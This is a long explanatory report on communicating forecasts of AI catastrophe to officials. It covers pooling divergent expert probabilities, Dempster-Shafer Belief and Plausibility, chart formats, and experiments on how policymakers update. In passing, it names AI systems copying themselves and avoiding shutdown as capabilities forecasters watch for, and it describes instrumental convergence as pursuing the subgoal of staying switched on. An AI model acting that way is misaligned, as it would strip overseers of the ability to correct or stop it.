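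The average is correct if the official thinks one group has the right probability but has no idea which one. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are judging the same evidence and she wants a compromise between their readings of it. Lohn favours a version of it in such cases, partly because of a property called external Bayesianity, which means that when new evidence changes both groups' odds by the same factor, she gets the same result whether she combines the forecasts before or after the update. If new evidence doubles the odds of catastrophe for both groups, their forecasts move to 0.2% and 40%, and the geometric mean rises to 3.5% in either order. The average is 20.1% if the groups update first and 22.3% if she combines the forecasts first.

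Extreme forecasts also affect the geometric mean much more than the average. If the sceptics said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average would still be about 12.5%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.06%. A few people who give very small numbers can therefore pull the geometric mean close to zero, while the average stays almost the same however sceptical they are.

Pooled numbers also depend on whom the researchers recruited. The institute chose equal numbers of sceptical and concerned people because it wanted to study their disagreement. If it had recruited 15 sceptics and 7 concerned people, and everyone had given their group's median, the average would have been 8.0% and the geometric mean 0.6%. The overall median would have been 0.1%, which would not have reflected the concerned group's forecasts.

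Giving both forecasts with the same denominator is more informative: "The median sceptic expects a catastrophe in 1 of 1,000 futures, and the median concerned forecaster in 250 of 1,000." A briefing should also explain how the groups were chosen. In a broader survey, many people might fall between them, and dividing respondents into two groups would then exaggerate the disagreement.

### Why do the forecasters disagree?

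An official who knows why the groups disagree can look for evidence that would settle the matter. The groups do not seem to disagree mainly because they misunderstand each other. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

The groups also agreed more closely on some other questions than in their headline forecasts. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, compared with 40% for the concerned group. However, they disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans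 as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

Some of the gap came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities.

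These differences will be hard to resolve soon. One of the most useful questions the participants found was whether, before 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems had dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found a similar divide, with one cluster of beliefs in which AI is a controllable tool and another in which it is an uncontrollable agent. Experts who thought future AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch AI off. These are correlations between answers, some of them weak, so they don't show that every expert belongs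 to one camp or the other.

The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field's suggestion that explaining such concepts would help people communicate about the risk seems sensible, but the correlation doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Only about 10% of the people contacted took part, and most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship. The sceptics in the institute's project hardly changed their forecasts after learning the arguments in detail.

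### Do people judge better when they see several forecasts?

A designer with dozens of forecasts can show all of them, a few of them or a summary. *Striking a Balance* (2024) tested these options with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States, which participants knew only as "a type of disease". The study used five sets of 24 to 44 forecasts, each looking four weeks ahead. Participants estimated the number of deaths and the range of possible outcomes by clicking on a chart, then saw the real number and rated their surprise from 0 to 100.

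In the first experiment, 695 participants each saw one of seven designs. One design showed every forecast as a line. Another grouped the forecasts into eight clusters by where they ended and showed one line from each. The rest combined the forecasts further, up to a confidence interval and a single average line. The table compares four of these designs. People who saw every forecast were off by roughly 93 pixels on the chart.

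| Design | Error, compared with showing every forecast | Surprise, compared with showing every forecast | Odds that a person's range contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight selected forecasts | 15 pixels lower | 9 points lower | No clear difference |
| Confidence interval | No clear difference | 6 points higher | 45% lower |
| Violin plot | No clear difference | 11 points higher | 61% lower |
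| Average only | No clear difference | 10 points higher | 82% lower |

The researchers added the design with eight forecasts seven weeks after the others, and the people who saw it were younger on average, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 389 new participants. Eight forecasts again led to less error than the full set (by 10 pixels) and less surprise (by 9 points), although the difference in error was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

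Unlike the accuracy scores in most chart experiments, these results measure how close participants came to the actual outcome, even when most forecasts were far from it. The researchers classified the forecasts as aligned with the outcome in only one of the five sets. Choosing one line from each cluster gives a lone outlier as much space as a large group of similar forecasts, which helps when the majority is wrong. This design might have done worse if the forecasts had been more accurate.

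The same feature could mislead an official reading about AI. Suppose 40 forecasters expect some capability in the 2030s and one expects it next year. With one line for each cluster, the single forecaster could look as important as a group of ten. Labeling each line with the number of forecasters it represents would reduce this problem, but adding detail can create others. In the first experiment, a design that merged similar paths and darkened the common ones did worse than eight plain lines, perhaps because people fixated on the darker lines.

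A pooled forecast could instead appear beside a row of dots, one for each forecaster. The chart would need a clear label because it would look like a quantile dotplot, in which each dot represents a possible future. The official could easily read 11 concerned forecasters out of 22 as a 50% chance of catastrophe.

### Does a statement of low confidence make people more careful?

Forecasters can also disclose thin evidence by adding a sentence about how confident they are in the forecast as a whole. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) tested this with people acting as an electricity grid operator. Participants had to decide whether to switch off a circuit in an area at high risk of fire before the wind exceeded 50 miles per hour.

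Participants saw a chart of the predicted wind speed with a 50% interval. They earned 5 cents for each correct decision, paid 2 cents whenever they switched the circuit off, and lost 10 cents if they left it on and the wind became dangerous. If p is the chance of dangerous wind, the two choices are worth the same on average when:

5(1 − p) − 10p = 5p − 2

This gives p = 35%, so participants should have switched the circuit off whenever the risk was higher. In the first experiment, 296 people each made 36 decisions. Some charts had a caption saying the forecasters' confidence was low, others had one saying it was high, and the rest had none.

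| Chance of dangerous wind | Average payoff from leaving the circuit on | Average payoff from switching it off | Effect of the low-confidence caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 cents | −0.75 cents | More people switched it off |
| 50% | −2.5 cents | 0.5 cents | Fewer people switched it off |
| 75% | −6.25 cents | 1.75 cents | Fewer people switched it off |

The low-confidence caption made people more cautious when the risk was below the threshold and less cautious when it was above. Fygenson and colleagues think the caption made people less sure which action the forecast justified. The high-confidence caption had little effect, except when the chance of dangerous wind was 95%.

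In all three rows, the low-confidence caption moved people towards the option that paid less. The researchers set the outcomes to match the probabilities on the charts whatever the caption said, but a real forecast with little evidence behind it may well be wrong, so people's reaction was not foolish. However, an official can't tell from the words "low confidence" whether the forecasters think the true risk is more likely to be higher or lower than the forecast.

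Two further experiments tested visual designs. The first, with 314 people, added icons to the caption, and the second, with 312, showed confidence through the interval's colour, transparency or edges instead. Most designs had about the same effect as the caption alone. People did not consistently respond differently to medium and high confidence, so readers may learn little more from a scale with three levels than from one with two. Red, yellow and green suggested danger more strongly than the other designs. This is a reason to avoid them in a chart of AI risk, where an official could take a red label to mean that a catastrophe is likely rather than that the forecasters know very little.

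A forecaster who writes "25%, low confidence" to encourage caution could therefore achieve the opposite. If the official thinks a 10% risk justifies action, the caption may make her less willing to act. It would be clearer to describe the evidence and say what the forecasters would expect if that evidence turned out to be wrong.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Forecasters may worry that officials will stop listening if they admit how little they know. The best-known test of this is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical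 range. The experiments concerned facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, which are much better understood than AI catastrophe.

Showing disagreement may be a little riskier. Fygenson and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people trusted summaries more than charts showing several forecasts at once. But in the COVID-19 experiments, *Striking a Balance* found few significant differences in trust between the designs. The clearest was in the second experiment, where people rated a chart of merged paths about 0.3 points less trustworthy on a 7-point scale than a chart of every forecast.

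People sometimes trust charts that don't prepare them for what happens. In the first experiment, people found the average line easier to understand than the full set of forecasts, but they were more surprised by the outcome after seeing the average. A forecaster who hides disagreement may gain some trust at first and lose more later, although with AI catastrophe the official may never learn which group of forecasters was right.

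### What would Belief and Plausibility add?

Lohn argues that a single probability is a poor way to describe AI risk because most of the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge rather than randomness. He proposes that analysts also report two numbers from Dempster-Shafer theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

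He illustrates them with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides can have one, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

For AI catastrophe, an expert would divide her certainty into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn writes this as a triplet, [C, N, I], and calculates:

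Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts with very different triplets can then give the same probability. One has [0.25, 0.75, 0], which gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 25%. The other has [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which gives 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 25%. Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25 for the first expert, but 0.001 and 0.997 for the second.

One way to turn these triplets into counts is to imagine a die with 1,000 sides. The first expert has seen every side, and 250 of them show a catastrophe. The second has seen only four sides, one of which shows a catastrophe, and knows nothing about the other 996. An official who heard only "25%" or "250 of 1,000 futures" could not tell the two cases apart. If she knew the difference, she might pay for more research in the second case, where there is much more to learn.

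The extra numbers could also show where experts disagree. Lohn gives the sceptics a hypothetical triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. These triplets give probabilities of catastrophe of 0.1% and 25%, but the two groups have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only on how much evidence there is against it. Lohn acknowledges that the real groups probably don't think this way, since their arguments suggest that the concerned group sees more evidence for catastrophe and the sceptics see more evidence against it. Their actual triplets are unknown because nobody asked for them.

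He recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it won't. The words are already familiar, and even Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, has agreed that it offers a rich language for describing evidence.

The numbers themselves are harder to defend because the formula for probability ignores I. An expert with a little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.01, 0, 0.99], would get a probability of 100%. An analyst could instead split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which gives a more sensible 50.5% here. But that rule would also change the second expert's probability from 25% to 49.9%, so the two experts in the example would no longer have the same probability.

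An analyst's assumptions can also change the combined Belief of several experts tenfold. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the result depends on how the analyst treats cases where the experts contradict each other. Dempster's rule discards those cases and gives a Belief of 0.042. Yager's rule counts them as ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

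Applied to the sceptical and concerned groups, with no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives:

(0.001 × 0.25) / (0.001 × 0.25 + 0.999 × 0.75) ≈ 0.03%

This is lower than either group's forecast, because the rule treats the concerned group's 75% as independent evidence against catastrophe. The two groups read much of the same material, so they are not independent, and Lohn says such cases call for a different rule. He also acknowledges that some combinations lead to paradoxes, citing the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In Zadeh's best-known example, one doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure it is concussion, while both give a brain tumour a 1% chance. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

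Readers could also misunderstand the new terms. An official who sees "Plausibility: 99.7%" may think that catastrophe is almost certain, when the number mainly reflects how little anyone knows. Lohn expects that high Plausibility could motivate more aggressive policy, but many unlikely disasters would also score highly because little is known about them, so the score would not help the official choose between them. If Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, the official also can't tell whether to adopt a rule that is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5%.

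Lohn reports no experiment on whether readers understand these numbers or make better decisions with them. He also thinks experts may give them less accurately than probabilities, which they have practised more. Until someone tests the numbers, a briefing could answer his two questions in words next to each group's count: "The median concerned forecaster expects a catastrophe in 250 of 1,000 futures, mainly because more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. The median sceptic expects a catastrophe in 1 of 1,000, mainly because the world usually changes slowly. Neither group has seen a comparable case."

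## How do policymakers respond to forecasts in different formats?

Most of the experiments on charts used students or people recruited online. Unlike them, officials often have a view before they see a forecast, and some represent a government that has already taken a position. A format that helps a student read a forecast correctly may not help an official who already understands the forecast but disagrees with it.

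### What happened at the Paris climate conference?

*COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) tested three charts on 217 policymakers at the 2015 United Nations climate conference. About half were active negotiators, and eight headed their delegations. Each policymaker first estimated the probability that global warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or above 4°C if countries kept their pledges on emissions. The interviewer then described one possible path for emissions, showed a chart of the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked for the four probabilities again.

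All three charts had a box marking the average and the middle 90% of the models' predictions. They differed in how many individual predictions they also showed as dots. The last column of the table gives the change, compared with the plain box, in the chance that a policymaker's answer for a temperature range moved closer to the models' forecast.

| Chart | Policymakers | How informative they found it (1 to 7) | Chance of moving closer |
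|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 72 | 4.6 | – |
| Box, with dots for the models outside it | 69 | 4.6 | About the same |
| Box, with a dot for every model | 73 | 5.0 | 16 to 19 percentage points higher |

The effect of showing every model is quite uncertain: the estimate is 16 points with a standard error of 6, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 28. Only 18% of policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the rest. Without rescaling, the estimate was 12 or 13 points. When they measured the total distance between a policymaker's four probabilities and the forecast, the difference between the charts was no longer significant. The dots seem to have moved more answers in the right direction, but perhaps not by much.

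One likely reason for the effect is that policymakers who saw every dot could count how many of the 30 models fell between 2°C and 3°C, which nearly answered the next question. Those who saw only the box had to guess how the predictions were spread inside it. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of countable dots from the benefit of extra information. A fourth chart showing the same predictions as a smooth curve would have helped separate the two.

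The dots also represented climate models, so the display was closer to a row of dots with one per forecaster than to a quantile dotplot, where the dots represent equally likely futures. Climate models can share the same errors, as forecasters can, so 6 models out of 30 don't necessarily amount to a 20% chance.

Most policymakers kept much of their original view, whichever chart they saw. About 19% adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their four answers. The average distance between their probabilities and the forecast shrank by about a fifth. Negotiators were roughly 13 percentage points less likely than the other policymakers to move closer. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have been reluctant, consciously or not, to give answers that differed from their country's position.

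The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 business students who had spent months preparing to play negotiators in a simulation. The students started with beliefs similar to the policymakers' but were less confident in them, and 25% adopted the forecast almost exactly. With the plain box, the students were about 21 percentage points more likely than the policymakers to move closer to the forecast. Showing every model made no clear difference to the students, so the gap shrank to about 5 points with that chart.

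Testing these charts only on students would have suggested that the dots were useless. But the evidence that the dots helped policymakers more than students is fairly weak, because the difference is statistically significant under only some methods of analysis. The students may also have had less room to improve.

Moving closer to a forecast is not always an improvement. As Bosetti and colleagues acknowledge, a policymaker who knows about disputes over the models could reasonably give more weight to her own view. This would be even more reasonable with AI, where forecasters disagree by a factor of 100 or more about some risks. Bosetti and colleagues asked policymakers in Paris for their own probabilities "based on the projections", so someone who misread the chart and someone who distrusted it could give the same answer. Researchers running an experiment with AI forecasts should ask officials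 what the forecast is before asking whether they believe it.

### Do officials notice how uncertain a result is?

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran a set of experiments with 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers from national governments, and the rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations. The experiments measured how much weight people gave to new evidence about a quantity:

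New estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate)

A person with k = 0 ignores the new result, and a person with k = 1 adopts it completely. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, and whose beliefs follow a normal distribution, the right weight depends on how uncertain she was and how uncertain the new result is:

k = (variance of old estimate) / (variance of old estimate + variance of new result)

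Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and then reads a study that found a rise of 5. If the study's standard error is also 1, the weight she should give it, k, is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5, and her new estimate should be 4. If the standard error is 2, k is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and her new estimate should be 3.4. An official who ignores the confidence interval would give both studies the same weight.

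One of the experiments varied the format. Participants estimated a temperature and then saw new information in one of four forms: a single estimate; the estimate with a confidence interval; both of these with the range containing the middle half of the values; or all of these with the highest and lowest values. People who saw only the single estimate gave the new information 0.09 to 0.13 less weight than people who saw everything. Adding the confidence interval barely reduced this difference, but adding the range for the middle half removed most of it.

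If the same held for AI, an official whose own predicted date was 20 years from the forecast would move it about two or three years less when she saw only a median. The effect is small, and like the result from Paris it shows only that people respond more when they see more of a distribution. All four forms were summary statistics, so none was a frequency format. Vivalt and Coville also stress that the four forms contained different information, so people should not have reacted to them identically.

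Another experiment tested for "variance neglect", or paying too little attention to confidence intervals. Participants gave their expectations for a school programme, saw two invented study results with narrow or wide intervals, and gave their expectations again. The weight they gave the results depended less on interval width than it should have, but the evidence was noisy. The difference was significant in only one of three versions of the analysis, and only 55% of the calculated weights fell between 0 and 1, the range for sensible answers.

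People also gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected. In a simulation based on the estimated biases, a typical participant who read six studies would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 points instead of 4.1, with a 95% interval 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. An official with the same bias might give too much weight to a reassuring AI forecast, although these experiments were about aid programmes that people hoped would succeed.

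Policymakers expected larger benefits than researchers did and were more certain of them, despite being less familiar with the programmes. But bias did not differ significantly between policymakers, aid staff, researchers and a comparison group recruited online. Some groups were small, so moderate differences could have gone undetected. The result at least gives no reason to think that officials avoid the mistakes other people make.

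A follow-up experiment with online participants compared two ways of describing a study's precision. Participants could spend tokens to see a study's result before making a guess for a bonus. The table shows how many tokens they were willing to spend, on average, for the most and least precise studies.

| Description of the study | Most precise | Least precise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 tokens | 17.4 tokens | 5.0 |
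| Equivalent sample size | 25.9 tokens | 14.6 tokens | 11.3 |
| What a perfect reader would pay | 39.8 tokens | 4.9 tokens | 34.9 |

People responded about twice as strongly to sample sizes as to intervals, but still much less than they should have. They were also willing to pay more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval describing the same study, which suggests they did not understand what the percentage meant. No officials took this test, so the results only suggest what might help them.

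Sample sizes could also mislead readers of AI forecasts, because surveying more experts gives a more precise estimate of their average opinion but doesn't make the date of the event more certain. An official who reads that 1,580 researchers took part may trust the median year much more than she should.

### Does a change in belief lead to a different choice?

In Vivalt and Coville's study, 308 of the participants also divided a small amount of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. The researchers picked one person at random and carried out that person's decision. Before deciding, participants saw real results for both programmes, but the cash transfer results they saw varied. When these showed an effect one percentage point larger, participants gave 7.1 points more of the money to cash transfers. When the confidence intervals extended 5 points either side of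 the estimate instead of 2, they gave 8.4 points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research.

People therefore reacted to wide intervals when they spent money, even if they gave the intervals too little attention when revising their beliefs. Leaving a wide interval out of an AI forecast may remove an official's main reason to pay for more research. The decision was closer to real policy than those in most experiments, but the sum was small, no minister had to approve it, and each person's choice was unlikely to be carried out.

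More accurate beliefs can also lead policymakers to make choices that researchers would not welcome. In a study by Briscese and List (2024), policymakers who had been too optimistic about a programme corrected their views when they saw the evidence, but then became less interested in running further experiments. Researchers who measured only beliefs would have missed this drop in interest and considered the result a success.

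In an experiment reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), national security professionals responded to proposals for risky action. Those who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support the action, and more open to gathering further information, than those who read them as words. This contradicts the common worry that precise numbers make decision makers reckless. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, particularly among those whose judgments were worst. Numbers may therefore be safer for officials reading a briefing than for untrained officials writing one.

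Both versions in that experiment described the chance of an event, so the result supports saying "20%" rather than "unlikely", but it does not show whether "20 of 100" would be even better.

*Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) concerns a problem of scale rather than probability. The researchers first asked senior US federal employees what stopped them from using evidence. The most common answers, from a list of ten, were that they did not know how to turn evidence into action and that they found its implications hard to interpret. The experiment itself involved 192 federal employees from 22 agencies in 2021, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

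Each employee read about six hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would support each one. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they affected the final goal or only a step towards it. The researchers measured how strongly that maximum cost rose with the programme's impact. A score of 1 would mean that the employee would accept twice the cost for twice the impact, and a score of 0 would mean that impact made no difference.

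Toma and Bell tested two aids. One showed two similar programmes side by side on screen. The other was a calculator that gave the annual cost per person affected. The last column of the table shows each score as the extra amount a person would pay for a programme with double the impact.

| Who answered | Presentation | Score | Extra value of double the impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | One programme at a time | 0.21 | 16% |
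| Public | With either aid | 0.42 | 34% |
| Officials | One programme at a time | 0.33 | 26% |
| Officials | With the calculator | 0.53 | 44% |
| Officials | Side by side | 0.59 | 51% |

Officials were somewhat more sensitive to impact than the 500 members of the public who took a similar survey, but both groups improved by roughly the same amount. The calculator used only figures that were already on the screen. Like natural frequencies, it helped by doing a calculation that people would otherwise have had to do themselves.

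An official may score below 1 for good reasons, such as caring about whether a programme helps the poorest as well as how many people it affects. But the aids did not change anyone's values, so the improvement suggests that some of the low sensitivity came from the difficulty of the task.

The aids worked mainly by lowering the value that officials gave to the less effective programmes. According to *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, a World Bank blog post about the experiment, using an aid did not change the decisions people later made without it. A ministry would therefore have to include such an aid in every briefing.

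The same approach could help an official compare two AI rules. In an invented example, one rule would cut the risk of some accident from 2% to 1%, and another, for the same price, would cut the risk of an equally harmful accident from 10% to 9.5%. If she reads about the rules in separate briefings, the second may seem more urgent because it deals with a larger risk. If she sees them side by side with the subtraction done for her, she can see that the first would prevent an accident in 100 of 10,000 futures and the second in 50.

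### Why did the Bank of England's critics want to drop its fan charts?

Experiments last an hour at most, but some institutions have given officials probabilistic forecasts for decades. In 1996, the Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecast as a fan chart, in which coloured bands widen from the latest figure into the future. In later versions, a dark central band had a 30% chance of containing inflation in any given quarter, and paler bands on either side brought the total to 90%.

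A fan chart is a set of intervals, but the Bank explained it in frequencies. In a note, it asked readers to imagine the same economic circumstances occurring on 100 occasions. The Bank's policymakers expected inflation to fall in the darkest band on 30 of those occasions, somewhere in the fan on 90, and outside it on the other 10. These occasions are imagined repetitions of a single event, as 100 possible futures for AI would be.

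In 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it stop publishing its fan charts. He thought the charts had weak conceptual foundations, received little public attention, and contained little useful information that the Bank could not communicate more directly. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios beside its main forecast to show what could go wrong and how interest rates might respond.

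The Bank has since made more use of scenarios. In May 2025, for example, it set out one in which weaker spending held inflation down and another in which wage and price growth was more persistent than in its main forecast.

Bernanke's review was an expert's judgement of one institution's practice, and he did not test whether people understood the fan chart better or worse than another format. His criticism is still relevant to AI timelines, because a fan chart shows how wrong a forecast could be but not why, and an official who wants to prepare for an early date needs some idea of what would cause it. But an official who reads two scenarios without probabilities can't tell which deserves more of her budget, and may treat them as equally likely.

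A briefing could combine the two approaches by describing how AI might transform the economy before January 2029 and adding that this happens in 28 of 100 futures in Kokotajlo's earlier forecast. The official would then know what to prepare for and how likely the forecaster thought it was.

### What have surveys measured about officials and AI?

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from US counties, towns and cities about their expectations for AI between 2025 and 2050. The surveys covered 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the surge of public interest in ChatGPT. Most questions asked whether AI would increase or decrease something, such as jobs, not how likely a particular outcome was.

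Across the two surveys, 22% of officials answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the US economy, and 26% did so for international conflicts. Fifty-two percent said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they would. These officials are probably less attached to a position than the negotiators in Paris were, so a clear forecast might influence them more.

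The officials' opinions also changed quickly between the two surveys. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74%. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out causes of these changes other than ChatGPT. Both surveys predate much larger advances in AI and are too old to represent what officials think in late 2026.

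Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed a lay audience at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded.

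The headline result, a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, so the reported median had to rise by 20 points. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the other 35, 29 chose a higher range and 6 a lower one.

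Only one of the answer ranges covered risks below 5%, and it was labeled "very unlikely or impossible", so a person who thought the risk was 3% and one who thought it was 0.003% had to choose the same answer. Clinicians in the earlier studies of violence gave lower probabilities when the scale had more options at the low end, and this audience might have done the same. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, which is probably a bigger reason why its median before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

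The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk, and some people may have given higher answers because they thought the speaker wanted them to. People who knew little about the subject changed their answers most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it before the talk, nine gave a higher range afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the 10 self-described experts gave a higher range.

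The two studies measured what people already believed, or how their beliefs changed after an hour of argument. Neither presented the same AI forecast in different formats, so they can't show whether an official would understand a timeline better as a median or as 20 dots.

The method that Bosetti and colleagues used in Paris would suit an experiment on this, but with larger groups. Suppose half of the officials who see a median and interval can correctly say whether a capability is more likely than not to arrive before their rule is ready. Researchers would then need about 145 officials per format, roughly twice as many as in Paris, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16-percentage-point improvement with a dotplot. Detecting a 5-point improvement would take about 1,560 per format.

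It is hard to recruit that many officials for interviews, but easier for short online surveys. The University of Warwick's *Policymakers Lab* already invites public servants and politicians from around the world to take such surveys. The researchers could also borrow from *What policymakers want* (2026), an experiment in which policymakers compared programmes and chose which to recommend for a trial or for full use. It varied the sample size, the cost and the type of study separately to measure how much each mattered.

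Researchers could vary the format, predicted date and source of AI forecasts in the same way. If officials recommended a faster rule whenever the date was earlier, regardless of whether they saw a median or dots, a ministry would have little reason to redesign its charts. But if changing the format affected their recommendations as much as moving the date by five years, the choice of chart would deserve almost as much care as the forecast.

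## Can readers learn to use a forecast when outcomes are few and late?

People in the bus experiment had 39 rounds of feedback before their last decision. An official who finishes one rule every four years would need 156 years to get that much. Everyone in the experiment had the same practice, so the results can't show how much the 50-dot chart would have helped without practice.

### What makes a learning environment kind or wicked?

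Robin Hogarth, the psychologist who tested simulated outcomes with Soyer, calls a learning environment kind when people get accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked when feedback is missing or biased. His example of a kind environment is meteorology, an example that Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) repeats for teachers. Meteorologists know how weather systems develop, have plenty of current data, and can see by the next night whether it rained.

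Feedback also has to come from the right setting. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019) traces this idea to a paper by Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, which separates the setting where people learn from the setting where they use what they learned. An official could have had twenty years of prompt, accurate feedback on car safety rules and still be badly prepared for decisions about AI.

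AI policy is a wicked learning environment in almost every respect. The official will see only one outcome. If the event happens in 2033, that matches one of the 20 futures in her forecast, but it would also fit a forecast with a median of 2030 or 2050. She may wait decades for the event, and she will probably have changed jobs by then.

Her own actions can also change the outcome. Hogarth took an extreme example from the physician Lewis Thomas. In early twentieth-century New York, a doctor became famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction and did not wash his hands between patients. He was infecting them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

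When a regulator acts on a warning and prevents an accident, the warning can look wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a serious AI accident a 25% chance by 2030 without a rule, and an official thinks her rule is equally likely to halve this risk or do nothing. She adopts it, and no accident happens by 2030. The chance of no accident was 87.5% if the rule works and 75% if it doesn't, so after years of waiting, her confidence that it works should rise only from 50% to 87.5 / (87.5 + 75), or about 54%.

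People usually treat an uneventful history as more informative than it is. Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga (2018), in *Experience and description*, argue that people can hardly help learning from experience, but find it hard to learn from events that could have happened and didn't. Someone who has had many safe encounters with a risk may ignore a warning about it, while someone with no experience of it may overreact to the same warning. An official who has used AI systems every day for three years without harm has little experience relevant to whether a much more capable system would be safe.

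### What feedback can an official get quickly?

A ministry can find out within minutes whether an official has understood a format, because the forecast itself contains the answers. For the forecast of 20 futures, it could ask:

1. In how many futures has the event happened by 2036? (10.)
2. In how many has it not happened by 2100? (4.)
3. If the rule takes effect in 2031, in how many does the event come in an earlier year? (5.)

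An official who gets one of these wrong can look at the chart again and see why.

She can't find out as quickly whether the forecast was accurate. If the event happens in 2029, a forecaster who gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2030 may have been wrong or just unlucky. To find out which, the ministry would need the results of many similar forecasts made in the same way.

Feedback on her decision is harder still. The ministry can check immediately whether her choice fits the forecast and the costs she has stated, as researchers did with the bus passengers, but this shows only that she was consistent. Whether she chose well also depends on how good the forecast was and on what would have happened if she had chosen differently, which she will never see.

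These kinds of feedback are easy to confuse. An official who answers every test question correctly may trust the forecast more, although she has only shown that she can read it.

### Can a simulation replace the missing experience?

A simulation gives people plenty of feedback, which helps them learn what a model implies. But the official can't use it to find out whether the model is right, just as engineers couldn't have used one to find out that the turbine alloys would break.

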